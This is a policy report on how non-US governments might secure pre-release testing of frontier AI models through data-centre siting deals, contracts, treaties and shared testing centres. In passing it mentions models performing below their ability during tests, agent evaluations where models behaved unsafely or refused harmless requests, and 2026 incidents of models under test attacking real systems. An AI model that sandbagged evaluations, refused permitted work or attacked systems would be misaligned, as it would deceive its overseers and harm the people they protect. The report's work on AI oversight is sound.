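Companies have good reason to run ordinary inference abroad, because users get faster answers from a nearby data centre. Training can take place anywhere with enough power, but few places have enough. Shamir and Negele cite an estimate that training one model could require 1 gigawatt (GW) at a single site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. In 2025 xAI's Colossus, one of the largest AI data centres at the time, used 0.3 GW.

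A government that hosts a training site would still need a law or contract entitling it to examine the model.

### The Gulf projects

The largest siting deal is in Abu Dhabi, where the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW campus in May 2025. According to the official announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, the Emirati company G42 will build the campus on 10 square miles and operate it with American companies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that it could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips (The National, 2025). The first phase is 1 GW, of which the partners planned 200 MW for 2026.

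The UAE gets investment and better access to chips. A person familiar with the plans told The National that approved Emirati organisations would get the chips they needed. In July 2026 the United States moved the country into a more trusted export-control category, A:5, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. But the announcement reserves the campus's computing power for approved cloud providers and American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. The UAE is also investing in digital infrastructure in the United States.

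The deal's inspections apply to the host. Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology must follow strict security rules and accept regular audits, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. The published terms do not let the UAE test a model before release, and they do not commit any developer to train one there. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes the campus as supporting computing in the region, which suggests it would be used for inference.

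President Trump announced a similar agreement with Saudi Arabia the same month. Brookings describes it as a plan to build frontier AI data centres and does not mention any Saudi right to test the models that would run in them.

### The technology prosperity agreements

In autumn 2025 the United States signed "technology prosperity" agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea. They cover cooperation on AI, quantum computing and other fields, and promote exports of American chips, data centres and models. Each has a clause on cooperation between the two countries' safety institutes, but none guarantees either institute access to models before release.

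The British text comes closest to providing for access before release. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, signed on 18 September, says the two countries' institutes will work towards best practice in measuring AI models, exchange staff, and improve their understanding of "the most advanced model capabilities". Testing models before release would improve that understanding, but the institutes could also improve it by reading each other's reports.

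Japan's clause, in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), is similar but more commercial. It gives the purpose of understanding advanced models as "to drive continued AI adoption". According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the South Korean agreement would likewise refocus the institutes' partnership on measurement and standards, and the United States will work with South Korea to reduce burdens on technology companies and remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. Digital Today reported in February 2026 that the two governments would set up a working group to implement the agreement.

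All three agreements are non-binding. The British one is weaker still because it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a broader trade deal. The United States suspended the British agreement in December 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Britain had to make substantial progress in the trade talks first. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that the Americans were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, which are unrelated to AI.

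Talks restarted in February 2026, but the revival was still only partial in October, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The two sides had not settled their disputes over Britain's online safety rules and its 2% tax on the revenues of large digital companies. American companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the agreement. The suspension did not seem to affect those plans at first, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns*, but Kirkwood reports that companies have since abandoned some of them.

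British testing continued while the agreement was suspended. AISI helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026. AISI's access came from its own arrangements with developers, and neither the agreement nor the promised data centres had added to it.

Merchant concludes that Australia, which is negotiating its own agreement, should insist on one that doesn't depend on unrelated talks. Japan's agreement already meets this condition because it took effect on signature. Either side can still leave it, after 180 days' notice if they cannot agree on a date. A standalone agreement would protect Australia's deal from a dispute over beef, but it would not oblige the United States to do anything.

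### Australia's Expectations and the Microsoft memorandum

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), published in March, sets out five expectations for companies that build data centres, covering the national interest, energy, water, jobs, and research. For example, companies should pay for their share of new power lines and offer computing capacity to Australian start-ups and researchers on favourable terms. None of the expectations concerns testing models.

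The Expectations are not law, but proposals from companies that ignore them get no priority in federal assessments. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says they leave implementation to future processes. Still, a faster decision can be very valuable to a company, and two large companies have already agreed to comply. Ayres and Charlton announced in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* that Anthropic had promised to align any future Australian operations with the Expectations. Microsoft made a similar promise in April 2026, when it also announced plans to invest A$25 billion in Australia.

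Microsoft's memorandum with the Australian Government (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborative research" with Australia's safety institute, including on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities. The company's public description went further, saying Microsoft would work with the institute to "monitor, test, and evaluate advanced AI systems", according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft commits A$25 billion to expand AI and cloud in Australia*. Neither version specifies testing before release, and the memorandum has no legal effect. Running another company's released models also would not allow Microsoft to promise access to that company's unreleased ones.

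The Australian government may soon be able to set a stronger condition. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, which will absorb the Expectations. The government could add a testing requirement for the largest data centres while it writes the standards.

### Proposals to trade sites for access

Merchant wants the new standards to make planning approval and grid access depend on companies promising continued service, fair prices and enough inference capacity for sensitive Australian uses. These commitments would let Australia run the models it needs, but would not give it a right to test them before release. She separately proposes that Australia's agreements with Washington and the developers name national-security evaluation as a shared task. She argues that hosting training would give Australia the leverage to get better terms.

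Shamir and Negele propose "special compute zones" in parts of the EU with plentiful electricity, such as the Nordic countries and France. Permits for an EU data centre take more than 48 months on average. In a zone, a project that met technical and environmental standards would get a decision within, say, 120 days, and automatic approval if officials missed the deadline. The EU could require security commitments from developers and computing companies in return for fast permits and partly subsidised power. These commitments would only protect models from theft, but the EU could also require developers to open their models to testing as part of the same deal.

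The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) comes closest to addressing testing before release. It suggests that auditors could examine unreleased models inside a secure enclave in Europe, so the weights never leave a trusted area. This would need only tens to low hundreds of chips, compared with the 100,000 or more planned for each of the EU's "gigafactories". A developer that already kept its weights in a European data centre could set aside a small part of the centre for testing, which would be easier to accept than sending the weights to a separate site.

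The think tank says these claims need further research. It asks whether companies would trade access for computing capacity at all, and whether Europe could bargain as a single party. The enclave idea also weakens the case for a huge building programme, because Europe could build a test site of that size without one. Such a programme would help mainly by giving developers another reason to bring their weights to Europe.

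### What a testing clause would contain

No published siting deal includes an enforceable right to test an unreleased model. In plain words, a clause that created one might read as follows:

1. This clause applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that a developer trains or runs at this site.
2. The developer will give the national safety institute at least 20 working days with the model before anyone outside the company, anywhere in the world, may use it. Other official testers may work at the same time.
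3. The institute will receive a version with the safeguards off. It may study the model's internals and fine-tune a copy inside a protected part of the site, but may not take the weights away.
4. The developer will not record the institute's questions. The institute will report serious flaws to the developer immediately and may publish its findings 30 days after launch.
5. A developer that misses a deadline will pay a fixed sum for each day of delay and lose its tax and electricity discounts until it complies.
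6. If another government forbids the test, the developer will say so in writing within two days and seek permission. It will not pay the daily sum while it waits, but the discounts will stop.
7. The site's owner will put these terms in its contract with every company that trains or runs such a model there.

Timing under the second provision depends on the first outside use because developers often give models to selected customers long before a public launch. The provision also covers inference sites, so a developer that planned to run a model in the country from launch day would have to load it there about a month early. The developer would be sending the weights anyway, so the main added burden would be protecting one more copy during that month.

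The penalties are financial because the host could hardly cut off the power without also interrupting the hospitals, banks and ministries that use the data centre. The sixth provision deals with requests like the one the White House made about AISI in September 2026. It could not override an American ban, but the host would learn about the ban quickly and stop paying for a benefit it was not receiving.

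The last provision is necessary because the developer may not be a party to the siting deal if a company such as G42 or NEXTDC owns the site. The owner could not guarantee access to a model controlled by its tenant unless the tenant had also agreed to provide it.

The clause does not let the host stop a launch. Developers would be much less likely to accept a veto, and a government that wanted one could seek it through a law on sales.

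### The legal basis for the clause

Planning law is a poor basis for the clause, because planning decisions are supposed to be about the use of land. In England, a planning condition must serve a planning purpose and relate fairly and reasonably to the development. A council can require a data centre to limit its noise or pay for a road junction. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of planning permission for a wind turbine in Gloucestershire because the council had taken into account the developer's promise to give part of its turnover to a community fund. The court regarded the promise as an attempt to buy permission. A promise to let AISI test a model would face the same objection, since the test is unrelated to the building's effect on its surroundings.

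Making a grid connection conditional on testing would also be difficult. Network companies in Britain and the EU generally must not discriminate between applicants, so a legislature would probably have to create a special category for large AI sites.

Laws on foreign investment are more suitable. Australia's treasurer can attach conditions to foreign investments to protect the national interest. British ministers can do so for some purchases of companies, land and other assets if they reasonably consider the conditions necessary and proportionate to deal with a risk to national security. A training site for models that can break into computer networks could plausibly pose such a risk. Rules against theft would be easier to justify on these grounds than a right to test the models, because a model could be stolen from the site but could attack British networks wherever it was trained.

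A contract is the best basis for access to models before release. A government that offers a company public land, a tax reduction or cheap electricity for a data centre can ask for this access in return, and the company can refuse. The contract can name an arbitrator and set the payment for a missed test in advance, so the government would not have to prove its losses. Subsidy rules would still apply, and the government would have to offer enough to make the deal worthwhile for the company.

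Some trade agreements limit what a government can demand from investors. Australia's agreement with the United States forbids either country to make permission for an investment conditional on transferring technology to someone in its territory. Handing over a copy of the weights might count as a transfer, but testing the model on the developer's own machines probably would not. The agreement has a separate, shorter list of conditions that governments may not attach to subsidies and other advantages, and it does not include technology transfer. This is another reason to tie the clause to a subsidy rather than to permission to build.

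### How leverage changes over time

A host has the most leverage before construction, when the company can still go elsewhere but wants to start quickly. Once the company has built the site, it cannot move the building or the power lines. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain", having seen governments demand better terms from foreign companies that had already paid for mines and oil wells.

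Delay is expensive for the owner of a finished data centre. Colossus cost about $7 billion. If its owner wrote off that sum evenly over five years, each idle day would cost about $3.8 million, and a 30-day dispute about $115 million. Merchant therefore argues that a company with expensive, scarce hardware in Australia could not easily withdraw.

But an AI data centre differs from a mine in ways that help the company. Unlike copper in the ground, chips become outdated within a few years, and the host depends on the company and the US government for new ones. The company can also copy a model to another country in hours, though the building stays behind. Local businesses and ministries also come to rely on the service. Australia plans to run its top-secret government cloud on a A$2 billion system operated by Amazon Web Services (AWS), with no alternative at that level of secrecy. A government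 in that position would hesitate to start a dispute with its supplier.

The host should therefore get the testing clause into the contract before construction begins. If it first demanded testing after construction, it would have less leverage, and the company could seek compensation under some investment treaties. The host could also grant its benefits in stages, for example by approving each new block of electricity only if the developer had honoured the clause for the previous year. This would give the host some leverage each time the company wanted to expand.

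### Competition among hosts

A company that dislikes one host's terms can use data centres in other countries, especially for inference. Merchant puts American hyperscalers' disclosed commitments at $36.2 billion in India, $18.1 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand also host large sites. If Australia alone demanded early testing, a company could serve much of the region from another country.

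The EU has a larger market but little of the hardware. Shamir and Negele report that it had 4.8% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in March 2025, compared with 74.4% for the United States and 14.1% for China. These figures are approximate because the data set covers only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputers. The EU plans to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but The Future Society warns that its global share could still fall because other regions are building faster. The most ambitious proposals would raise that share to 15%, which would require more than 50 GW, ten times the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus.

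Fewer countries can compete to host training. Merchant argues that the United States would want a host it trusts as much as Australia, which already has the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap. She says only Canada is a close rival among the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Britain has expensive electricity and little land, and New Zealand generates too little power. But the Gulf states have cheap energy, quick approvals and money to invest, and the 2025 agreements suggest that the United States does not insist on a Five Eyes partner.

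The United States also competes to host data centres. Brookings says the country as a whole connects them to power faster than almost anywhere else, although Merchant uses Virginia's long waits as evidence that companies will have to build abroad. Some American companies avoid the wait by building power stations next to their data centres. But several states are considering a halt to new data centres, and some counties already have one. If local opposition spreads, foreign hosts will be able to ask for more.

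### Whether a developer would train its best model abroad

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

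A drone attack on a data centre could deprive a developer of its machines for months in the middle of training, although the attacker would not obtain the model and the developer would keep its weights if it had copies elsewhere. A host government cannot guarantee in a contract that nobody will attack, and Brookings notes that stronger buildings, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

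Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, describes three other risks. Spies or insiders could steal the weights or sabotage the site. The host could use its own laws to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. The United States could become so dependent on foreign sites that their hosts gained leverage over American policy. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely or serious each risk is, but plans to do so in later papers.

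Two of these risks are what an outside government would want, because a testing clause gives it legal power over a company's operations and works only if the company depends on the site. The more firmly a host insists on examining unreleased models, the more reason a developer has to train them elsewhere. A close ally could reduce the problem by limiting its demands to a short test on the developer's own machines, with no power to delay the launch. The UAE would find it harder to reassure Washington, because its location exposes the site to attack and its ties to China raise fears of theft.

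A developer short of electricity might still train some models abroad, particularly in a country such as Australia or Canada. It would probably keep its most sensitive model at home, since training does not need to be near users and the United States would object most strongly to moving that model. Inference is much more likely to go abroad. For most host countries, the most realistic request is therefore that developers deliver finished models to local inference sites a few weeks before launch and let the national institute test them there.

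## Treaties and shared institutions

A siting contract can bind a developer but not the developer's home government, which kept new models from AISI in September 2026. Only an agreement between governments could bind that government, and no existing treaty gives one government the right to test AI models built in another country.

### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day, but China did not. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, obliges its parties to keep their public bodies' use of AI consistent with those three principles. For private companies, each party can either apply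 the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures".

Article 16 comes closest to addressing access, but it does not give anyone abroad access to a model. Members must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". Each government decides when testing is appropriate and could leave it to the developer.

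Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most unreleased frontier models would fall under that exclusion. Members can exempt activities that protect their national security, and the US government would probably refuse a foreign test on that ground.

Members must report regularly to a conference of all members on how they are applying the treaty, and exchange relevant findings about AI's effects on rights and democracy. An outside government could use the conference to ask how another member supervises its developers, but it could not use it to request access to a model.

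### The International Network and its joint tests

The main safety institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is not based on a treaty. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name a year later, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

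By October 2026 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had published three joint tests. In the pilot, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. They used three public sets of questions, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in many languages. The institutes mainly wanted to see how their own choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, changed the scores.

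*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Another model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. The safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%.

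In July 2025 the Network moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models behaved safely in only about 46% and 23% of tasks on average, in tests involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some of the failures were not dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request. The two models used to grade the agents reached different judgments from human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. A small institute that automates its tests to save money therefore risks getting unreliable results.

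In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on 119 hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time to see how much each affected the result.

None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The members share methods and publish their findings, so a government outside the Network can read the same reports. Britain and the United States tested unreleased models together in 2024, but under their own arrangements with developers.

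Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three joint tests, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The institutes that led a test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 test, but Singapore ran them. The records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run a model, and Canada's case suggests that money is not the whole explanation. The United States had no recorded role in the 2025 test.

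The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is also modest. It explains how to run existing tests that a computer can grade, but leaves out red-teaming, agents, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The omitted tests matter most to a government worried about hacking or biological weapons. The members plan to address agents next.

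According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about tests, but would still withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons and ways to get round the safeguards. This is sensible for anything an institute publishes, but members of the Network would need a confidential channel to warn one another about a particular unreleased model.

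### How arms inspectors get in

States have let foreign inspectors into more sensitive places than an AI laboratory. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If their findings do not match the declaration, the agency asks the country to explain, and its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

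The checks caught cheating in 1992, when samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But North Korea refused a further inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq was able to hide a weapons programme because inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

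Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their stocks and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit both. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country. The accused government cannot refuse, but the treaty organisation's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous if three-quarters of its members vote to do so.

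Both systems allow managed access, meaning the host may hide secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the chemical convention, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The host must then find another way to satisfy the inspectors about whatever it has hidden.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward precedent for outside governments because it doesn't require inspections of the five countries whose nuclear weapons it recognises, though they allow some voluntarily. An AI treaty on that model would require inspections of every member except the United States and China. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds both countries on the same terms as every other member. But a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending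 samples to laboratories abroad. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### What carries over to a model

Declaration is the treaty measure that carries over best to AI, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips and few companies make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that many steps in chipmaking involve only one to three companies, whereas the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The EU already requires developers to report large models. However, a declaration would miss later training, which can make a finished model much stronger with far less computing power than the original training used.

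Nuclear inspectors' method of accounting for material does not work for AI models. An inspector who weighs eight kilograms of plutonium at a site knows that it is not somewhere else. A developer can copy a model in hours, and inspectors who seal one copy learn nothing about the others. Nuclear inspectors also check whether material is where the state said it was, while AI evaluators have to measure what a model can do. Testing a model is less reliable than weighing plutonium because the model may perform below its ability.

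Managed access has close equivalents in AI testing. Letting a tester question a model without seeing its weights is much like covering a machine with a sheet, and a secure enclave could hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. The chemical inspectors' yes-or-no analysis would also suit a test for one known ability, such as completing a particular cyber range. It would not help testers search for abilities nobody has thought to list, which may be the more important task for a new model.

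A treaty could apply to frontier models even though private companies own them. Private companies also own most chemical factories, and the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to them through each member's national law. The convention also gave governments a commercial reason to join, because from 2000 members could no longer trade certain chemicals with countries that stayed out.

### An international agency with testing rights

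Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would borrow from the nuclear and commercial precedents. National regulators would require developers to announce large training runs, protect their weights and submit models to independent tests, and could eventually refuse permission for a release. The agency would align these national rules and check that countries enforced them. It would also promote research and the sharing of AI's benefits. The agency could grow out of the Network, starting with evaluations of frontier models and moving on to trial inspections of data centres.

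A "Secure Chips Agreement" would pressure countries to have their rules certified by the agency, because only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held it.

An outside government would be more confident that somebody had tested a new American model, but the design's national rules would not entitle it to run a test itself. A treaty could add that right, perhaps by giving agency staff, including people on loan from member governments, 20 working days with every declared model before anyone outside the company used it.

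China might join to get a reliable legal supply of chips. The United States might join because the agreement would turn its own export controls into rules that other countries help to enforce. But the threat of losing chips works on countries that import them, and American companies design most of these chips. The agency could therefore put real pressure on Brazil or Saudi Arabia but very little on the United States, whose models other governments want to test.

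The US government has also rejected the idea in principle. In its coverage of the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the Deccan Herald noted that the United States had rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control of AI. A US government that objected to a British test in September 2026 would be unlikely to accept a test by an agency with Chinese staff.

Auditors would rely on data centres to detect undeclared training runs. They would receive anonymised reports of how busy the chips were. They could also send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be working on an undeclared run. Auditors would learn nothing about the work itself. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also let a developer declare a training run honestly and later give the testers a weaker version of the model.

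Belfield accepts that the scheme depends on AI progress continuing to need more computing power in large, visible sites. Better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would make cheating easier to hide. Belfield also accepts that such institutions could take years or decades to build.

### A shared testing centre

Governments could instead share a testing centre. Developers would bring each new model to the centre, its staff would test the model, and every member government would get the results. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty provides a precedent for sharing results. Its monitoring network, designed to have 337 stations and laboratories around the world, sends data to all the countries that have signed. The network operates even though the treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. But a testing centre would need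 developers to provide their models, whereas an earthquake sensor can detect an explosion without anyone's permission.

The cost of a shared institute would be manageable. If twenty members equally split a budget the size of AISI's, which is £66 million a year, each would pay £3.3 million, a little less than Australia pays for its own institute.

The United States would have more reason to accept a shared testing centre than to accept an agency. It could insist that the centre be located in the United States, or that tests run on the developer's servers. A single site would also put a model at less risk than twenty separate testers. Developers would face one set of tests instead of twenty, which would address the complaint Meta's Nick Clegg made in 2024 about having to satisfy each jurisdiction separately.

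The main difficulty is deciding who receives the results. A full account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would be dangerous if any member leaked it, and the United States would not want China to have it. The centre could give the full report to the developer and its home government, and send the other members a summary with advice on what to fix. If China stayed out, the centre could still test Chinese models once their developers published the weights. China might join if its experts could help test American models, but that access is also the most likely reason for the United States to keep it out.

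A shared centre could also reproduce the division of labour in the Network's tests. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, and found that teams that designed a test without controlling the computers, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Still, they offer a practical remedy, in which each member leads at least one line of testing, runs the model itself and has the right to publish.

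The centre could easily tell if a developer released a model without submitting it, because the model would go on sale without a report from the centre. It would have more difficulty detecting whether a developer had submitted a weaker version for testing. The centre could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and later compare it with the model on the developer's servers, if the developer allowed access. Otherwise, it could ask the public version the same questions and compare the answers, though safeguards added after testing would change some of them. The centre would probably not detect a model that the developer used secretly within the company.

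*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, considers how the two countries could check each other's commitments. It discusses approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and warns that some methods are more mature than others. Any treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on what auditors can already check.

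### The Manchester Compact

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. In September 2026, Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact.

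It has four parts. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. The fourth part, which bears directly on access, is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks".

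The outline does not specify who the experts would be or who would choose them. They could be AISI staff, private auditors or academics, and they could check how a company manages risk by reading its documents, without access to its models. The outline also does not mention testing before release or any right for foreign governments to take part. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these may be more precise.

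Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This offer could help them sooner than the Compact because it doesn't need agreement from Washington or Beijing. AISI could train their testers or share its findings, as far as its arrangements with developers allow, but it could not give them access to OpenAI's models.

Conditions for the Compact are unpromising. In early September the G20 backed an American framework for light regulation of AI, with support from China and Russia, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that members preferred existing regulators to new ones, though they still differed on oversight and safety. The Star also reported that in the same week a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States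 of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI.

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The September framework gives some idea of how Britain might win it. Washington has just endorsed the use of existing bodies, so it could accept checks by its own safety institute, CAISI, more easily than checks by a new inspectorate. China might accept checks that applied equally to American and Chinese developers. Both countries might start by communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, but that American officials had announced plans for a line for such communication.

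Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. Britain could prepare for one by drafting a detailed agreement in advance, including a clause on testing before release. The incidents of July 2026, when models under test attacked real systems, led laboratories to change how they run their tests but did not produce an international agreement.

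The outline includes no penalties and no method of detecting a breach. If a company turned the experts away, the experts would know and could tell the public if their terms allowed it. But a hidden incident would become known only if the company, a member of staff or the victim disclosed it, so the Compact would need to protect people who report one.

### Building a frontier model together

Outside governments could use a model before release without asking for access if they owned it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes Oxford researchers and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle-sized economies build one together. It cites as precedents Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Members would share the cost of training, which depends little on how many people later use the model.

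The paper gives these projections, in billions of dollars, for the most expensive training run and computing cluster of each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, which on these figures would buy roughly one leading cluster in 2028. Several American companies will each want their own. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the United States had 1,079,000, almost fourteen times as much. The EU's five planned gigafactories would add at least 500,000 chips between them. The paper's forecast that they will arrive by 2027 looks optimistic given how slowly data centres get permits in the EU.

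Researchers may be easier to find. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how many the project could recruit, since it includes people who left for California long ago, and highly cited researchers do not necessarily know how to train a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries and an inspiring purpose could bring many researchers home, though the project would have to compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

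The most serious objection is that the partnership would trail the frontier. Its supporters concede that it cannot match American spending in the short term, but point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for much less money. Staying a year behind would be cheaper. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, matching the performance of 2027's $2.8 billion training run would cost about $1 billion in 2028. This estimate assumes the partnership could learn or rediscover the algorithms, and it excludes the cluster, the staff and the failed experiments.

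The best open-weight model trails the closed ones by only about three months. A partnership whose model lagged by more than that, let alone by a year, would have spent billions on something worse than a free Chinese model. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences restrict how governments may use some open models, and that security agencies may stop companies from publishing the strongest ones. The members' own model would then be worth much more, so building one is an expensive form of insurance.

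The time needed to set up a shared institution is another problem. CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. By the paper's projections, the price of a leading training run would rise more than tenfold in four years.

Belfield's version avoids the lag by including the United States. Washington, its allies and the leading companies would jointly train frontier models at highly secure sites. Allied governments would then share in the best model instead of buying access to it. But the United States already has the companies, so it would be giving its allies a share of something it can keep to itself. It might agree if training became too expensive for private investors, or if it wanted allied money, electricity and sites.

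### Whether access brings safety

*Access is Not Safety*, published by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey in August 2026, makes a different case for a partnership. A government that can use or test a model still has no say in how the developer trains it, how closely anyone supervises it or how soon the next one arrives. They argue that safety depends on decisions that only a model's builders make during training and testing, such as rewarding honesty and taking care not to reinforce bad behaviour. Hatz also co-wrote the Oxford paper, so this argument develops that one and isn't independent support for it.

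Proponents of a partnership expect Europe to stay well behind the United States in computing power through 2030. Newer techniques can spread one training run across data centres in several countries, which would help Europe combine its chips, but nobody has yet shown that the most attractive of these techniques work at the scale of the largest models. Proponents also accept that a partnership would not automatically put safety first. Members that had spent billions would have the same reason as any company to find their model safe enough to release, and their institutes would be testing their own governments' product.

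Access alone does not make a model safe, but it has improved safety somewhat. AISI's findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, although AISI has no say in training. A partnership would have deeper influence than this, but only over its own model. Even if it trained that model perfectly, criminals could still use an American or Chinese model to attack a Swedish hospital, so Sweden would still need someone to test those models before their release.

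## What outside governments can bargain with

An outside government has leverage if it can make agreement more attractive, or refusal less attractive, to whoever controls access. To test a model before release, it has to persuade both the developer and the developer's home government. Either can block a test, as some developers did in 2024 and the White House did in September 2026.

### Two parties to persuade

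An asset that gives a country influence over Washington may give it none over an AI developer, and vice versa. Anthropic does not buy gallium, so a gallium refinery gives a country no direct influence over it. A large public contract for Claude would interest Anthropic but not the White House. The think tank British Progress therefore argues in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Britain's access to AI should serve the interests of both Washington and the developers.

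Influence over a developer can sometimes become influence over its government. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anton Leicht described a developer that has promised a country access in return for a data centre. If Washington then restricted exports, the developer would have a reason to lobby for an exemption, to avoid breaking the contract and losing the computing capacity.

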